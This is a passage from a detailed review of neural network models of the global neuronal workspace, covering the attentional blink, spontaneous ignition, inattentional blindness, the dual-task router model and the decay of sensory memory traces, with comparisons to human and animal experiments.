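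Boost and bounce explains this result well, because a run of targets contains no distractor to interrupt the boost. Bowman and Wyble explain lag-1 sparing by letting T2 share the burst of attention and the token meant for T1, so people lose the order of the two items. In *Modelling the Attentional Blink*, they had also used an earlier version of the model to predict that sparing depends on elapsed time and not on position in the stream, and that a more distinctive T2 can impair T1. The second prediction does not distinguish the theories, because mutual inhibition would also let a strong T2 suppress a T1 that is only just becoming established. In a later version by Wyble and colleagues, a continuing run of targets keeps attention engaged, so the model also accounts for longer runs.

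A defender of the workspace can argue similarly that targets arriving together form a single content and can ignite as one, so that the limit applies to episodes instead of items. *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function* describes lag-1 sparing in much these terms, with a close second target apparently entering along with the first. The loss of order fits this reading. But the 2003 network cannot merge T1 and T2, because their columns in C and D inhibit each other from the start. Merging them would require excitation between the columns, or a rule for when inhibition begins, and would make the model's prediction depend on how the brain divides a stream into episodes.

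### Which job the blink demonstrates

The attentional blink demonstrates competition only in the sense that processing T1 reduces the chance of reporting T2. The same word at the same brightness can be reported or missed depending on what came before it. The 2003 model explains this by having T1's representation inhibit T2's. In the serial binding account, T2 is missed because attention is withheld from it, and in the boost and bounce account, a distractor triggers the blink.

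The idea that reverberation holds information is inferred from the timing. In the human experiment, T1 is gone within 43 milliseconds, yet people can miss T2 at 258 milliseconds, so something must last several hundred milliseconds. That could be continued firing in T1's neurons or a slow binding process that keeps attention unavailable. The blink gives the least support to the idea that reverberation amplifies activity. People's late brain responses are larger when they see T2, but a response that lasts longer can also produce larger late waves, even if the loop adds little to its initial strength.

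Recordings from single neurons in the higher areas could distinguish the workspace account from serial binding. If reverberation causes the blink, neurons that represent T1 should keep firing for as long as T2 is blocked, and T2 should get through when they stop. If serial binding causes it, those neurons could stop firing once T1 has its token, and T2 would recover when binding ends.

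## The 2005 model of spontaneous activity and missed stimuli

In the 2003 simulation, the first target fills the workspace and the second cannot get in. People also miss stimuli when no outside event has just caught their attention, for instance when they are lost in thought. The theory's explanation is that workspace neurons are always active and produce a succession of internal states even without sensory input. Dehaene and Changeux explored this idea in 2005 with the same four-area network. They built it up in stages, from a neuron to a column to four connected areas, and switched off or weakened particular parts along the way. Their main interest was spontaneous activity, but these changes also tested what reverberation does in the model.

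### A column on its own

Throughout the paper, Dehaene and Changeux vary only the current that represents arousal. This current models the combined effect of the systems that release acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin across the cortex and thalamus when an animal wakes up. Their voltage equation subtracts it, so a more negative value excites the neurons more. They tried values from 0 to −2 microamperes per square centimetre, the unit for all currents below.

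In a single column, voltages began to oscillate at a current of about −0.8, at 30 to 35 cycles a second, and the neurons began to fire at about −0.9. The oscillation's amplitude grew smoothly from zero as arousal rose. When Dehaene and Changeux replaced the neurons with ones that could not oscillate alone, and let their firing thresholds vary at random, the column still settled into a rhythm of 40 to 45 cycles a second. The rhythm came from the loop inside the column, in which signals run from the thalamus to layer 4 of the cortex, then to the upper layers, the deep layers and back to the thalamus. Transmission delays take 15 milliseconds of each trip, and the neurons' response times bring the total to about 25, which makes about 40 trips a second.

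A column therefore does reverberate, and this affects when its neurons fire. But when the stimulus ended, their firing quickly fell back to the spontaneous level. In terms of the one-unit circuit, the local loop is too weak to have a stable high level of activity. It is also fast, because all the excitatory connections within a column act on AMPA receptors.

A single column does not jump between two states either. With inputs lasting 500 milliseconds, the effects of arousal and stimulus strength added up almost smoothly, except that very weak inputs produced no spikes at low arousal and a few at higher arousal.

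### Four areas, with feedback and without

When the four areas are connected, a very brief stimulus still sends a single pulse of firing from area A up to area D, but a stimulus longer than a critical duration makes the neurons in area A fire in two successive peaks. The first peak lasts longer for longer stimuli. The second comes with the feedback, and the whole network then stays active for 200 to 300 milliseconds.

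Dehaene and Changeux then disabled the feedback connections. The first peak survived, but the second disappeared, and the network went back to firing only while the stimulus lasted, like the isolated column. When they made the feedback weaker or sparser instead, a stimulus had to last longer to ignite the network, and past some point no stimulus could, however strong. Removing feedback had abolished the blink in the 2003 runs. Judging by the 2005 runs, this was probably because T1 never ignited the network and so had no lasting activity to shut out T2.

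The comparison changes two things at once, though. Feedback connections are the only ones in this network that use the slow NMDA receptors, so cutting them removes every source of slow excitation as well as every long-distance loop. Silverstein and Lansner's patch of cortex sustained its patterns without any long-distance loop. Testing whether the loops or the slow excitation matter here would require giving an isolated column some slow connections of its own and seeing whether it then held its activity. Dehaene and Changeux do not describe such a simulation.

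The critical duration also depends on arousal. At a current of −1.0, a 5-millisecond stimulus could ignite the network. The shortest stimulus that worked lasted 15 milliseconds at −0.8 and more than 30 at −0.6. At −0.6 the undisturbed network has neither spikes nor oscillations, but a long enough stimulus can ignite it. Dehaene and Changeux tentatively compare this state with the minimally conscious state, in which patients show fluctuating signs of perceiving their surroundings. At still lower arousal, no stimulus ignites the network, and the response goes no further than the first area. They see a parallel in sleep, when sounds activate the thalamus and the auditory cortex but not the wider network of frontal and parietal areas.

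They propose the duration of the shortest visible flash as a clinical measure, since it should lengthen with sleep loss and perhaps shorten with nicotine, which acts on one of the arousal systems. But weak feedback and low arousal both raise the threshold in the simulation, so a patient who needs a longer flash could have either problem.

### One stimulus, two outcomes

Near the threshold, the stimulus alone does not determine the outcome. Dehaene and Changeux fixed arousal at −0.9 and presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. The first peak appeared on most trials, even in area D, and varied only a little. The second peak was either absent or strong and prolonged. Firing rates in area A between 75 and 225 milliseconds after the stimulus fell into two clusters. They counted a trial as ignited if the rate exceeded 40 spikes a second and as failed if it stayed below 15. The average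 voltages of the two groups were almost identical until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, when they separated sharply.

As in the 2003 model, the state of the neurons when the stimulus arrives fully determines the outcome. Dehaene and Changeux looked for a recordable sign of that state. They compared firing rate, average voltage, and the size and phase of the oscillation in the 100 milliseconds before the stimulus. Only the phase in area A predicted ignition, which was more likely if the first spikes arrived while the neurons were already slightly excited. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was just under 0.045, and if the four measures were independent, at least one would reach that level by chance about one time in six.

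Evidence on phase in people is also mixed, and it concerns the slower alpha rhythm, which has a cycle of about 100 milliseconds, against roughly 25 in the simulation. Some studies have found that alpha phase just before a faint flash predicts whether people detect it, but several others have failed to replicate this. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, gave six people 6,020 trials each. Sensitivity averaged 1.54 and varied with phase by about 0.21, and the effect was significant in three of the six people individually. At the best phase, people detected more targets and reported fewer that were not there. If a good phase simply brought neurons closer to firing, as it does in the 2005 network, false reports should have risen along with correct ones. Pilipenko and colleagues conclude that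 phase changes the amount of noise in the brain's response.

The two clusters have better support. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, played vowels hidden in noise to 20 people while recording their brain activity from the scalp. They point out that variation between trials can distinguish an all-or-none process from a graded response that rises steeply near the threshold, whereas the average response cannot. If a barely audible vowel ignites the workspace on some trials but not others, responses to it should vary more than responses to a vowel that is always or never heard. Up to about 200 milliseconds, the variation was flat or rose slightly with loudness. From 250 to 300 milliseconds onwards, it peaked at the threshold of hearing.

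The same pattern appeared when people did an unrelated task and did not have to report anything about the vowels, so reporting did not cause it. The networks were largely the same, apart from some frontal areas linked to executive control. As with the blink, the human responses diverge considerably later than the simulated ones.

### What ends an ignition

As in the earlier simulations, spike-rate adaptation ends the ignited state. Each time a cortical excitatory neuron fires, the conductance of its adaptation current rises by 0.01 millisiemens per square centimetre, and the increase fades slowly. In a neuron firing at 50 spikes a second, this conductance reaches about 0.07 after a quarter of a second, which is about 70 per cent of the leak conductance that pulls the neuron back to rest. At this point the excitation from other neurons can no longer keep it firing.

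When Dehaene and Changeux set adaptation to zero, an ignition lasted almost indefinitely. Intermediate values gave intermediate durations. They warn that the figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds comes from their choice of parameters and is only indicative. They consider it a general result that each ignition lasts for a roughly fixed time, however long the stimulus that caused it.

Dehaene and Changeux tested this with longer stimuli. Any stimulus that ignited the network and lasted less than about 230 milliseconds produced about 230 milliseconds of activity, so the duration of the activity did not show how brief the stimulus was. Longer stimuli produced activity that lasted as long as they did, because by then the neurons had adapted and could not continue alone. They compare this with a 1970 experiment by Robert Efron, in which two people judged the duration of brief flashes. Below a critical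 length, every flash seemed to last about 130 milliseconds, and above it their judgments were accurate. The model shows the same pattern, but its critical length is about 100 milliseconds longer. Dehaene and Changeux leave open whether local circuits or the global loop produce the effect in people.

Recordings during longer stimuli partly fit this account. Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, showed pictures for 300 to 1,500 milliseconds to ten patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain. Activity in the visual areas revealed the kind of picture for as long as it stayed on the screen. In the prefrontal and parietal cortex, the same information was present mainly from 150 to 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, however long it remained. The simulation would lead one to expect roughly this pattern,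 with a burst of fixed length in the higher areas and activity that lasts as long as the stimulus in the lower ones. But for long stimuli, Dehaene and Changeux show only the firing of area A.

A fixed burst is a problem for the theory because people keep seeing a picture for as long as they look at it. One answer, which the theory's proponents gave for a large test of rival theories, was that the prefrontal cortex ignites briefly when a picture appears and again when it disappears, with the content stored silently in between. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, found the expected brief response at onset, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses in the preregistered analysis. The 2005 network has no column for a blank screen and so could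 not ignite when the picture disappears, which means the missing response at offset does not count against it.

The prediction has since changed. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) write that the theory predicts a brief ignition followed by active maintenance of the content for as long as a person is conscious of it. They expect a second ignition only if the person notices the offset. The 2005 network cannot maintain content like this unless its adaptation is much weaker or something repeatedly reignites it. Active maintenance in the prefrontal cortex is also hard to reconcile with the short-lived information that both groups of researchers found there.

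### Ignition without a stimulus

When the four areas are connected and arousal is high enough, the network sometimes ignites by itself. For 200 to 300 milliseconds, the neurons for one content fire together at 50 to 100 spikes a second in all four areas, while inhibition silences the competing columns in C and D. The firing almost always starts in area D and spreads downwards, whereas firing caused by an outside stimulus spreads upwards.

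Spontaneous ignitions were rare at arousal levels between −0.6 and −1.0, where Dehaene and Changeux had tested the response to outside stimuli. Beyond −1.2, ignitions occurred in a steady stream. When the network had more than two contents available, it activated them in random order.

Dehaene and Changeux tested how a spontaneous ignition affects the response to an outside stimulus. Their simulation gives exactly the same result each time it starts from the same state, so they could replay a stretch of activity, at a current of −1.0, in which the columns for stimulus 1 ignited spontaneously. They replayed it several times, adding stimulus 2 at a different moment in each run. If stimulus 2 arrived before or after the spontaneous ignition, it ignited the network normally. If it arrived during the ignition, it evoked only a first wave through areas A and B, which sometimes reached C and D but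 never started to reverberate. If it arrived just before the ignition was due, it prevented the spontaneous ignition.

Spontaneous activity therefore has opposite effects at different levels. Ongoing oscillations bring neurons closer to firing and make weak stimuli easier to detect, but a full ignition shuts stimuli out. *Assessing Consciousness* (2005), the journal's plain-language summary, states that spontaneous activity competes with outside stimuli more often than it helps them, whereas Dehaene and Changeux describe the interaction as mostly helpful. Their results suggest that the network should detect outside stimuli best at an intermediate level of arousal, but they do not report detection rates across the full range of arousal.

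### Does this explain inattentional blindness?

Dehaene and Changeux propose that the blocking explains inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something in plain view. In the best-known demonstration, people count basketball passes in a film, and about half do not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. On the 2005 account, counting keeps the workspace occupied, so the gorilla gets only a first wave of visual processing. This predicts strong frontal and parietal activity before the unnoticed object appears, and a brief response to the object in specialised visual areas. At the time, Dehaene and Changeux could cite only one brain-imaging study of inattentional blindness in support of the second prediction, and they relied mostly on evidence from the attentional blink.

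The simulation models daydreaming better than it models counting passes. The gorilla is on screen for about five seconds, as long as some 20 ignitions. For a viewer to miss it, every one of those ignitions would have to represent something else, with no gap long enough for the gorilla to trigger its own. But the spontaneous ignitions come in random order, and nothing in the network ties them to a task. Dehaene and Changeux acknowledge that selecting relevant stimuli requires a reward system, which they left out.

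Whether people miss a stimulus also depends on what they are looking for. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked people to count how often either the black or the white squares bounced off the edges of a display. An unexpected shape then crossed the screen for five seconds. Of the participants, 29 per cent failed to report the shape when its colour matched the squares they were tracking, compared with 87 per cent when it matched the other squares. In the 2005 network, an ignited content inhibits its competitor regardless of how similar the two are.

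*A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* handles colour more naturally. It describes the Conscious Turing Machine, an abstract computer in which many processors submit items, each with an intensity, to a knockout competition. The machine broadcasts the winner to all the processors. While the machine counts passes by players in white, its vision processor gives a low intensity to anything black, so the gorilla rarely wins. The paper treats this as roughly equivalent to the blocking in the 2005 simulation. However, the two mechanisms should produce different brain activity. In the 2005 network, the missed stimulus evokes a normal first wave and is blocked later. If the brain lowers the intensity of ignored colours from the start, the first wave should be smaller.

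This machine has competition without reverberation because it chooses a new winner in every round. In the simplest version, an item's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total intensity, so even a faint item can win eventually. Suppose, for illustration, that the gorilla has a 1 per cent chance in each round and there are ten rounds a second. Over five seconds, its chance of winning at least once is about 39 per cent, so some viewers would notice it and others would not. A long-lasting object can therefore go unnoticed without a continuous series of ignitions to block it.

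Nartker and colleagues also question whether the missed objects are really unseen. Across five experiments with more than 25,000 people, those who denied noticing anything still reported some of the object's features better than chance as a group. In the first experiment, 63.6 per cent of them correctly chose the side where a line had appeared, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People were also generally reluctant to say they had noticed something.

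An all-or-none account can accommodate the 63.6 per cent. If about 27 per cent of the people who denied seeing the line had seen it, and the rest guessed, the group would score the same. The 2005 network also leaves the first wave intact, and that wave could bias a guess. It is harder to explain this way why people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still scored above chance, and why accuracy in the group that said no was higher when confidence was lower. These results suggest degrees of noticing, which the simulation cannot represent because each content has only one column per area and either ignites or does not.

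### Which jobs the removals separate

| Change to the network | Amplification | Holding |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one column | Local response only | Firing ends with the stimulus |
| Disable feedback between areas | Second peak disappears | Firing ends with the stimulus |
| Weaken feedback or thin it out | Only longer stimuli ignite, and eventually none | Duration once ignited not reported |
| Lower arousal | Only longer stimuli ignite, and eventually none | Duration once ignited not reported |
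| Remove adaptation | Initial build-up should change little | Ignition lasts almost indefinitely |

Cutting the feedback removes both amplification and holding, and the two can hardly be separated for the shortest stimuli. Because of the delays between layers, feedback from area B cannot reach area A until about 18 milliseconds after area A's thalamic cells fire. A stimulus of 5 or 15 milliseconds is over by then, so everything the feedback adds to the response comes after the input has ended, and the same spikes count as both amplification and holding. With a longer stimulus, one could measure amplification separately by comparing firing with and without feedback while the stimulus is still present. Dehaene and Changeux show the response to a 100-millisecond stimulus but do not make that comparison.

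Removing the adaptation current mainly changes how long an ignition lasts and has little effect on amplification. In the first 50 milliseconds, a neuron firing at 50 spikes a second emits only two or three spikes, so its adaptation current is still small when the network ignites. Removing the current should also change how long competition lasts, because the inhibition that keeps other contents out continues as long as the first content is firing. A network without adaptation would presumably stay on the first content that ignited it. None of the 2005 runs removes the inhibition between columns, so they cannot show what competition contributes separately.

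The network is also too small to settle some of these questions. Most runs use only two stimuli, so in them each content competes with a single rival. Each area has one column per content, so the higher areas repeat what the lower ones represent, whereas in real cortex higher areas represent more abstract features.

### Removing late activity in animals

The clearest prediction from the removals is that disrupting feedback should reduce the second peak in sensory areas and leave the first unchanged. Dehaene and Changeux suggested testing this by cooling or inactivating higher areas. They cautioned that an experimenter probably could not interrupt every loop at once, so the threshold might rise but ignition might still occur.

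Experiments on mice have since come close to this. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of methods for controlling neurons with light, describes one in which researchers silenced the connections from the secondary motor cortex down to the primary touch area. The fast response to a touch on the hind paw did not change. The slower second wave shrank but did not disappear, as one would expect if other loops remained. The mice also became worse at telling touches apart.

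*Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* reports an experiment in which the primary visual cortex itself was silenced from 200 milliseconds after a visual change. This left the initial response intact and impaired performance only in sessions where the mice reacted slowly. A defender of the theory could argue that practised, fast responses do not need the workspace, or that ignition ends sooner in a mouse's small brain. Neither experiment shows whether the animals stopped being conscious of the stimulus.

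Gibbons and colleagues plan a more direct test. They will silence the prefrontal cortex in mice and stimulate it electrically in macaques to see whether the stimulus an animal received can still be identified from activity in its parietal cortex. By their criteria, the workspace theory passes only if this information declines in the mice and changes in the macaques. However, the stimuli will be strong and long-lasting. In the 2005 network, weaker feedback first affects brief stimuli near the threshold, and a strong stimulus can still ignite the network if enough feedback is left. The 2005 simulation could therefore still be right even if the parietal information remains. Using barely detectable stimuli would test it more severely.

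## Models of two tasks done at once

In the 2003 and 2005 simulations, a new stimulus that arrives while the workspace is occupied evokes a first wave of activity and is then lost. In experiments on the psychological refractory period, however, people usually respond correctly to the second of two stimuli, such as a letter that closely follows a tone, but they respond late. According to *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, the delay occurs even when the two tasks use different senses and different types of response. Something must keep the second stimulus available until the first task is over, which neither of the earlier networks could do.

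### A network that connects one task at a time

In *The Brain's Router* (2010), Ariel Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues model two tasks done at once with a network of about 21,000 neurons, more than 20 times as many as in the 2003 model. The network has a chain of three areas for each of two senses. Within each area, neurons that represent the same thing excite one another. This excitation is strongest in the third area, where a stimulus leaves a trace that lasts a few hundred milliseconds.

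Both chains lead to the router, a set of neurons that connects stimuli to responses. Router neurons add up the signal from the third sensory area until their firing reaches a threshold, which triggers a burst in the motor neurons. They can do this because they excite one another, partly through slow NMDA receptors, and so lose little of the signal they have already received. The single self-exciting unit does the same when w is close to 1.

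A third population, the task-setting neurons, determines which parts of the router can work. It has one group for each task, and each group excites itself and the router neurons for its task while inhibiting the other group. Without this support, router neurons add up the sensory signal only partially and never reach the threshold. When the modellers removed the connections from the sensory areas to the task-setting neurons, the sensory areas still responded strongly, but the network made no response. The task-setting neurons provide the task bias that Maia and Cleeremans found missing from the 2003 network.

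Without further control, the network sometimes responded to T2 first. The modellers therefore added a small bistable network that enforces the order. A 100-millisecond input switches it on before T1 appears, and its own feedback loop keeps it active. It inhibits the task-setting neurons for T2 until the response to T1 switches it off.

Separate parts of this model perform the three functions that all depended on one set of feedback connections in the 2003 network. The third sensory area holds a stimulus, the router turns its signal into a full-sized response, and the task-setting neurons compete.

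### A trial in which T2 waits

When T2 arrives through the other sense 100 milliseconds after T1, it sends a normal wave of activity up its own sensory chain because nothing inhibits it there. In the third area, the neurons for T2 keep one another firing. They also send steady input to T2's router neurons, but this input causes little firing without support from the task-setting neurons.

Meanwhile, T1's router neurons reach their threshold and the network responds to T1. The response triggers inhibition that resets the task 1 neurons and releases the task-setting neurons for T2. These still receive input from T2's trace, so they become active and open T2's part of the router, which starts adding up what is left of the trace. Feedback also strengthens the trace then.

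At short lags, presenting T2 a millisecond earlier makes it wait a millisecond longer. This delay disappears at lags beyond about 300 milliseconds. The modellers then made each stage of task 2 harder in turn. Adding an area to T2's sensory chain slowed the response at long lags but not at short ones, because at short lags the network completed the extra step while T2 was waiting. Making T2 more ambiguous, which slows the router, delayed the response at every lag. Human response times show both patterns.

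The model also predicts that recordings of spikes in the router will show T2 processing starting only when task 1 ends, but that recordings of input currents there will show activity earlier, while T2 is still waiting.

### A trial in which the trace fades

To produce a blink instead of a delay, the modellers added a mask to the same network. Immediately after T2, they stimulated other neurons in the first area of the network's sensory chain for 100 milliseconds, which made T2's trace fade faster. At a lag of 50 milliseconds, the network responded correctly to T2 on 49 per cent of trials and made no response on 47 per cent. At 500 milliseconds, it responded correctly on 90 per cent. The modellers call trials with a correct response "seen" and trials with no response "unseen", which assumes that a response is a good measure of seeing.

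At short lags, the outcome depended mainly on how long task 1 took. On a typical unseen trial, T1's response came late, and by the time the task-setting neurons for T2 were free, too little of the trace was left to activate them. T2's early sensory response was also slightly smaller on unseen trials. The modellers changed the length of the wait by making T1 stronger or masking it:

| T1, with T2 50 ms later | Response time to T1 | Time from T2's onset to T1's response | Correct responses to T2 |
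|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 396 ms | about 346 ms | 49% |
| 10% stronger | 318 ms | about 268 ms | 76% |
| Masked | 869 ms | about 819 ms | 26% |

A stronger T1 therefore helps T2. In models where T1 and T2 compete directly, a stronger T1 should harm T2 more. People miss T2 less often when a blank follows T1, which favours the router on this point. The two networks differ because an ignition in the 2005 simulation lasts for a roughly fixed time, whereas T1 keeps the router busy for as long as the decision takes. A recent experiment with 19 infants of three and a half months, which Dehaene describes in his lecture on timing, is consistent with this. On trials where a picture of a teddy bear engaged the infants strongly, judging by their brain waves, several measures suggested that they missed a face shown 1.2 seconds later.

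*The Brain's Router* is inconsistent about whether the task-setting neurons for T2 respond on unseen trials. They fail to respond in the simulations, but in the list of predictions at the end, they are active on both seen and unseen trials. An experiment that recorded from such neurons could therefore support one passage and contradict the other.

### Where the bottleneck comes from

The network handles one task at a time because the modellers made the task-setting groups inhibit each other. Each sense has its own part of the router and its own motor neurons, so without this inhibition the two tasks could probably run side by side. The modellers acknowledge that the inhibition is strictly necessary only when tasks conflict, as in the Stroop task, and their two tasks do not. They suggest that the brain may apply it to all tasks because it cannot predict which ones will conflict. Another reason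 they offer is that the brain has too few neurons to give every possible link between a stimulus and a response its own group. Different links must therefore share neurons, so two patterns active at once would blend into a wrong one.

In *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, Sigman and Dehaene (2006) had people do two tasks at once without knowing which would come first, and found signs that people actively set up the tasks, in addition to a central bottleneck. The bottleneck may not be universal. *Concurrent brain responses to separate auditory and visual targets* suggests that when tasks differ greatly in content, the brain may be able to process them in parallel even in the frontal and parietal network that the theory identifies with the workspace.

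Zylberberg's own later work weakens the claim that the router hardly starts on T2 before task 1 ends. Zylberberg, Ouellette and colleagues (2012) had three people each complete 10,000 trials in which they classified a tone and then decided which of two flickering patches was brighter on average. The brightness changed at random 25 times a second, so the researchers could compare the changes on correct and incorrect trials to find which moments had influenced the decision. Light shown while the person was still busy with the tone influenced it.

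They then fitted a decision model to the response times. While task 1 was under way, people accumulated evidence about T2 at 75, 41 and 74 per cent of the normal efficiency. At a lag of zero, this lengthened the decision by an average of 86 milliseconds, and passing the decision to the motor system took another 159 milliseconds. About two thirds of the delay arose after the decision. In the simulation's terms, the connection to the response is more of a bottleneck than the accumulation of evidence.

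*Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* reports that people finish task 1 before starting task 2 on some trials and start task 2 early on others, with different effects on the speed of the first response. An average over these trials could look like partial sharing even if no single trial involved it.

### A circuit that forgets and retrieves

T2 can wait only if its trace survives, and the router model builds on a simulation of how traces fade. In the 1960s, George Sperling and others flashed arrays of letters for 50 milliseconds. People could name only a few letters when asked for all of them, but they did well when a tone right after the flash indicated which letters to report, whichever letters those were. As *Visual memory* explains, this means that they briefly had access to the whole array. The advantage fades within a few hundred milliseconds.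 Psychologists call this fading store iconic memory.

Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Neurophysiological bases of exponential sensory decay and top-down memory retrieval*, simulated the loading, fading and retrieval of sensory memory in one circuit. Two groups of neurons each represent one stimulus, excite themselves and compete with each other. Without feedback from higher areas, the circuit has only one stable state, in which activity is low. A stimulus gives one group an advantage, which decays once the stimulus ends. Feedback then adds the same current to both groups, which gives the circuit several stable states of high activity. If enough of the advantage remains, the group that was ahead wins.

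The two-unit circuit shows roughly how this works. With τ = 100 milliseconds, w = 0.4, c = 0.3 and enough background input to keep both units firing, w + c is 0.7. Any difference between the units then decays with a time constant of 333 milliseconds, so 41 per cent is left after 300 milliseconds and 5 per cent after a second. If feedback doubles the effect of both connections, w + c becomes 1.4, and the remaining difference grows by a factor of 2.7 every 250 milliseconds until the weaker unit falls silent. The feedback carries no information about which stimulus came first, and only amplifies the trace that holds this information.

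If the trace is very weak when feedback arrives, random noise can push the wrong group ahead. Longer waits make this more likely, but the retrieved activity is just as strong when it is wrong.

In *Forget before you remember*, a commentary on the model, Engel and Andrieux (2010) list several predictions. The time the trace takes to fade should not depend on the strength of the stimulus. Blocking NMDA receptors should impair retrieval, since the slow fading relies on them. If self-excitation is stronger in higher visual areas, traces should also last longer there. They also point out two gaps. The modellers switched the feedback on and off by hand, and experiments show that a competing task harms the trace in ways that passive decay does not explain. The router model fills the first gap, because its response to T1 determines when help for T2 arrives.

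*A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex* supports part of this picture. It traces iconic memory to the decaying activity of neurons in low-level visual areas. A cue can lead higher areas to store the information in a lasting form only if it arrives while these neurons are still active. Traces last longer further up the visual hierarchy, but fewer can coexist there. The exponential fading is not itself evidence for reverberation, because *A dynamic neural resource model bridges sensory and working memory* obtains it from a simple temporal filter on the sensory response, much as a unit without any loop fades with time constant τ.

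### Delay and loss in human brains

If the router model is right, doing another task at the same time should delay only the late stages of the response to T2. Dehaene and Mariano Sigman tested this in a 2008 experiment. People responded with the right hand to say whether a number was larger or smaller than 45, then with the left to say whether a tone was high or low. The tone came 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds after the number. Measured from the number's appearance, people responded to the tone at about 990 milliseconds when the lag was 0 and 1,040 when it was 300, so delaying the tone by 300 milliseconds delayed the response by only about 50. Increasing the lag from 900 to 1,200 milliseconds delayed the response by about 260.

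The electrical response to the number was the same at every lag. The tone's early wave, the N1, stayed locked to the tone, but it was about a fifth smaller at short lags, presumably because people were attending to the number. The tone's P3 was late at short lags, as were people's responses to the tone. Brain scans also showed delayed activity in parietal and prefrontal areas.

Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2011), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying attentional blink and psychological refractory period*, found that T2 could be either late or lost with the same stimuli, so stimulus differences between this experiment and studies of the blink need not be the reason for the two outcomes. Frontal activity later than 350 milliseconds was delayed when people responded late and absent when they missed T2, and it depended strongly on how quickly they completed task 1. In the router model, the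 same kind of variation in the speed of task 1 produces both outcomes.

Sébastien Marti, King and Dehaene then tracked the processing of both tasks over time in *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* (2015). People judged the pitch of a tone and then whether a rapid stream of letters contained a Y or a Z. The researchers trained decoders on magnetic recordings of brain activity from trials with the longest lag, where the tasks did not interfere, and applied them to the shorter lags. The early stages of processing the letter hardly changed. When people missed the letter, the activity it evoked was already weaker about 300 milliseconds after it appeared, and the late stage failed. When they did report the letter at a short lag, the middle stage was weaker and lasted longer, and the late stages came later.

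The two sequences of processing ran in parallel for several hundred milliseconds, but after about 500 ms they pushed each other apart in time. The late stages of task 1 became shorter when people processed the letter. On blinked trials, these stages looked the same as if there had been no second task. Marti, King and Dehaene conclude that the results contradict models in which the tasks share resources, and that a simple queue model is incomplete. The router model is incomplete in the same way, because in it T2 has no effect on task 1.

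### Whether people notice the wait

If T2 waits outside the workspace, people should be unaware of it until task 1 ends. Dehaene describes two experiments that tested this using people's own reports. In one, people estimated how long each response had taken. Their estimates were good when they did one task. When they did two, their estimate for the second response stayed the same at every lag, although the response was actually much slower at short lags. In the other experiment, people also judged when the letter had appeared relative to their decision about the tone. When it had appeared during the tone task, they placed it at the end of the task or later.

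Dehaene takes this as evidence that T2 becomes conscious late. But he also argues in his lecture that the brain reconstructs the timing of events afterwards, so perceived time can differ from physical time. If so, people might have experienced the letter promptly but judged that it appeared later because they were too busy to register the time. The judgments are therefore consistent with delayed access but do not establish it.

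Cues shown after a stimulus has gone provide a more direct test. Dehaene describes an experiment that Claire Sergent and others published in 2013. A faint grid appeared for 50 milliseconds, at a contrast where people identified its orientation on about 80 per cent of trials without help. A 50-millisecond cue then drew attention either to where the grid had been or elsewhere. When the cue drew attention to the grid's location, people identified the orientation better, detected the grid more reliably and rated it as more visible. If people had already either seen or missed the grid before the cue appeared, the cue should not have changed how visible it was.

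The cue might only have helped people remember a grid they had seen poorly. *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* (Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues, 2016) tested this by having people match the orientation of the stimulus. A better memory should make their answers more precise, while access to a stimulus they would otherwise have missed should make them guess less often. Cues after the stimulus reduced guessing and had little effect on precision. *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* (Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues, 2024) found an effect even without a prompt telling people which item to report, and the effect was larger for less visible targets.

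*Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* reports a result that does not fit easily with the idea of late access. A sound played after the target, on the same side, made people respond faster, although the researchers had expected a later start to conscious processing to slow them down. They suggest that response time may depend on when access begins, so a cue that triggers access also speeds the response.

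Together, these results distinguish two stages of holding a stimulus. A sensory area can hold it for a few hundred milliseconds after it disappears, though the person may not be able to report it. The workspace can then take it up late and hold it in a form available to other processors. Persistence alone therefore does not show that a stimulus is in the workspace, since a sensory area may be holding it until the workspace takes it up.

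### Memory without sustained firing

In the models so far, a trace consists of neurons that are still firing. It could also consist of a change in their connections. In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed a model of this kind, in which, as *Forget before you remember* summarises it, short-term plasticity enhances the recurrent excitation behind working memory. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up at its synapses, and for a second or so each spike releases a larger share of the available transmitter. The firing also uses up some transmitter. If u is the share released and x is the amount available, the connection's strength is proportional to the product ux. Between spikes, both return to their resting values:

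du/dt = (U − u)/τF

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τD

Suppose U = 0.2, τF = 1.5 seconds and τD = 0.2 seconds, and a burst of firing leaves u at 0.8 and x at 0.2. At first, the connection is slightly weaker than at rest. A second later, the transmitter has recovered but u is still about 0.51, so the connection is two and a half times as strong as at rest. After three seconds it is still 1.4 times as strong. A weak input to the whole network will now make this group fire first and inhibit the others. This input resembles the uniform feedback in the 2009 circuit, except that the neurons can be silent between the burst and the input. The network then needs reverberation to retrieve the memory but not to hold it. With more background input, the group in the Mongillo model fires in periodic bursts that renew the strengthening.

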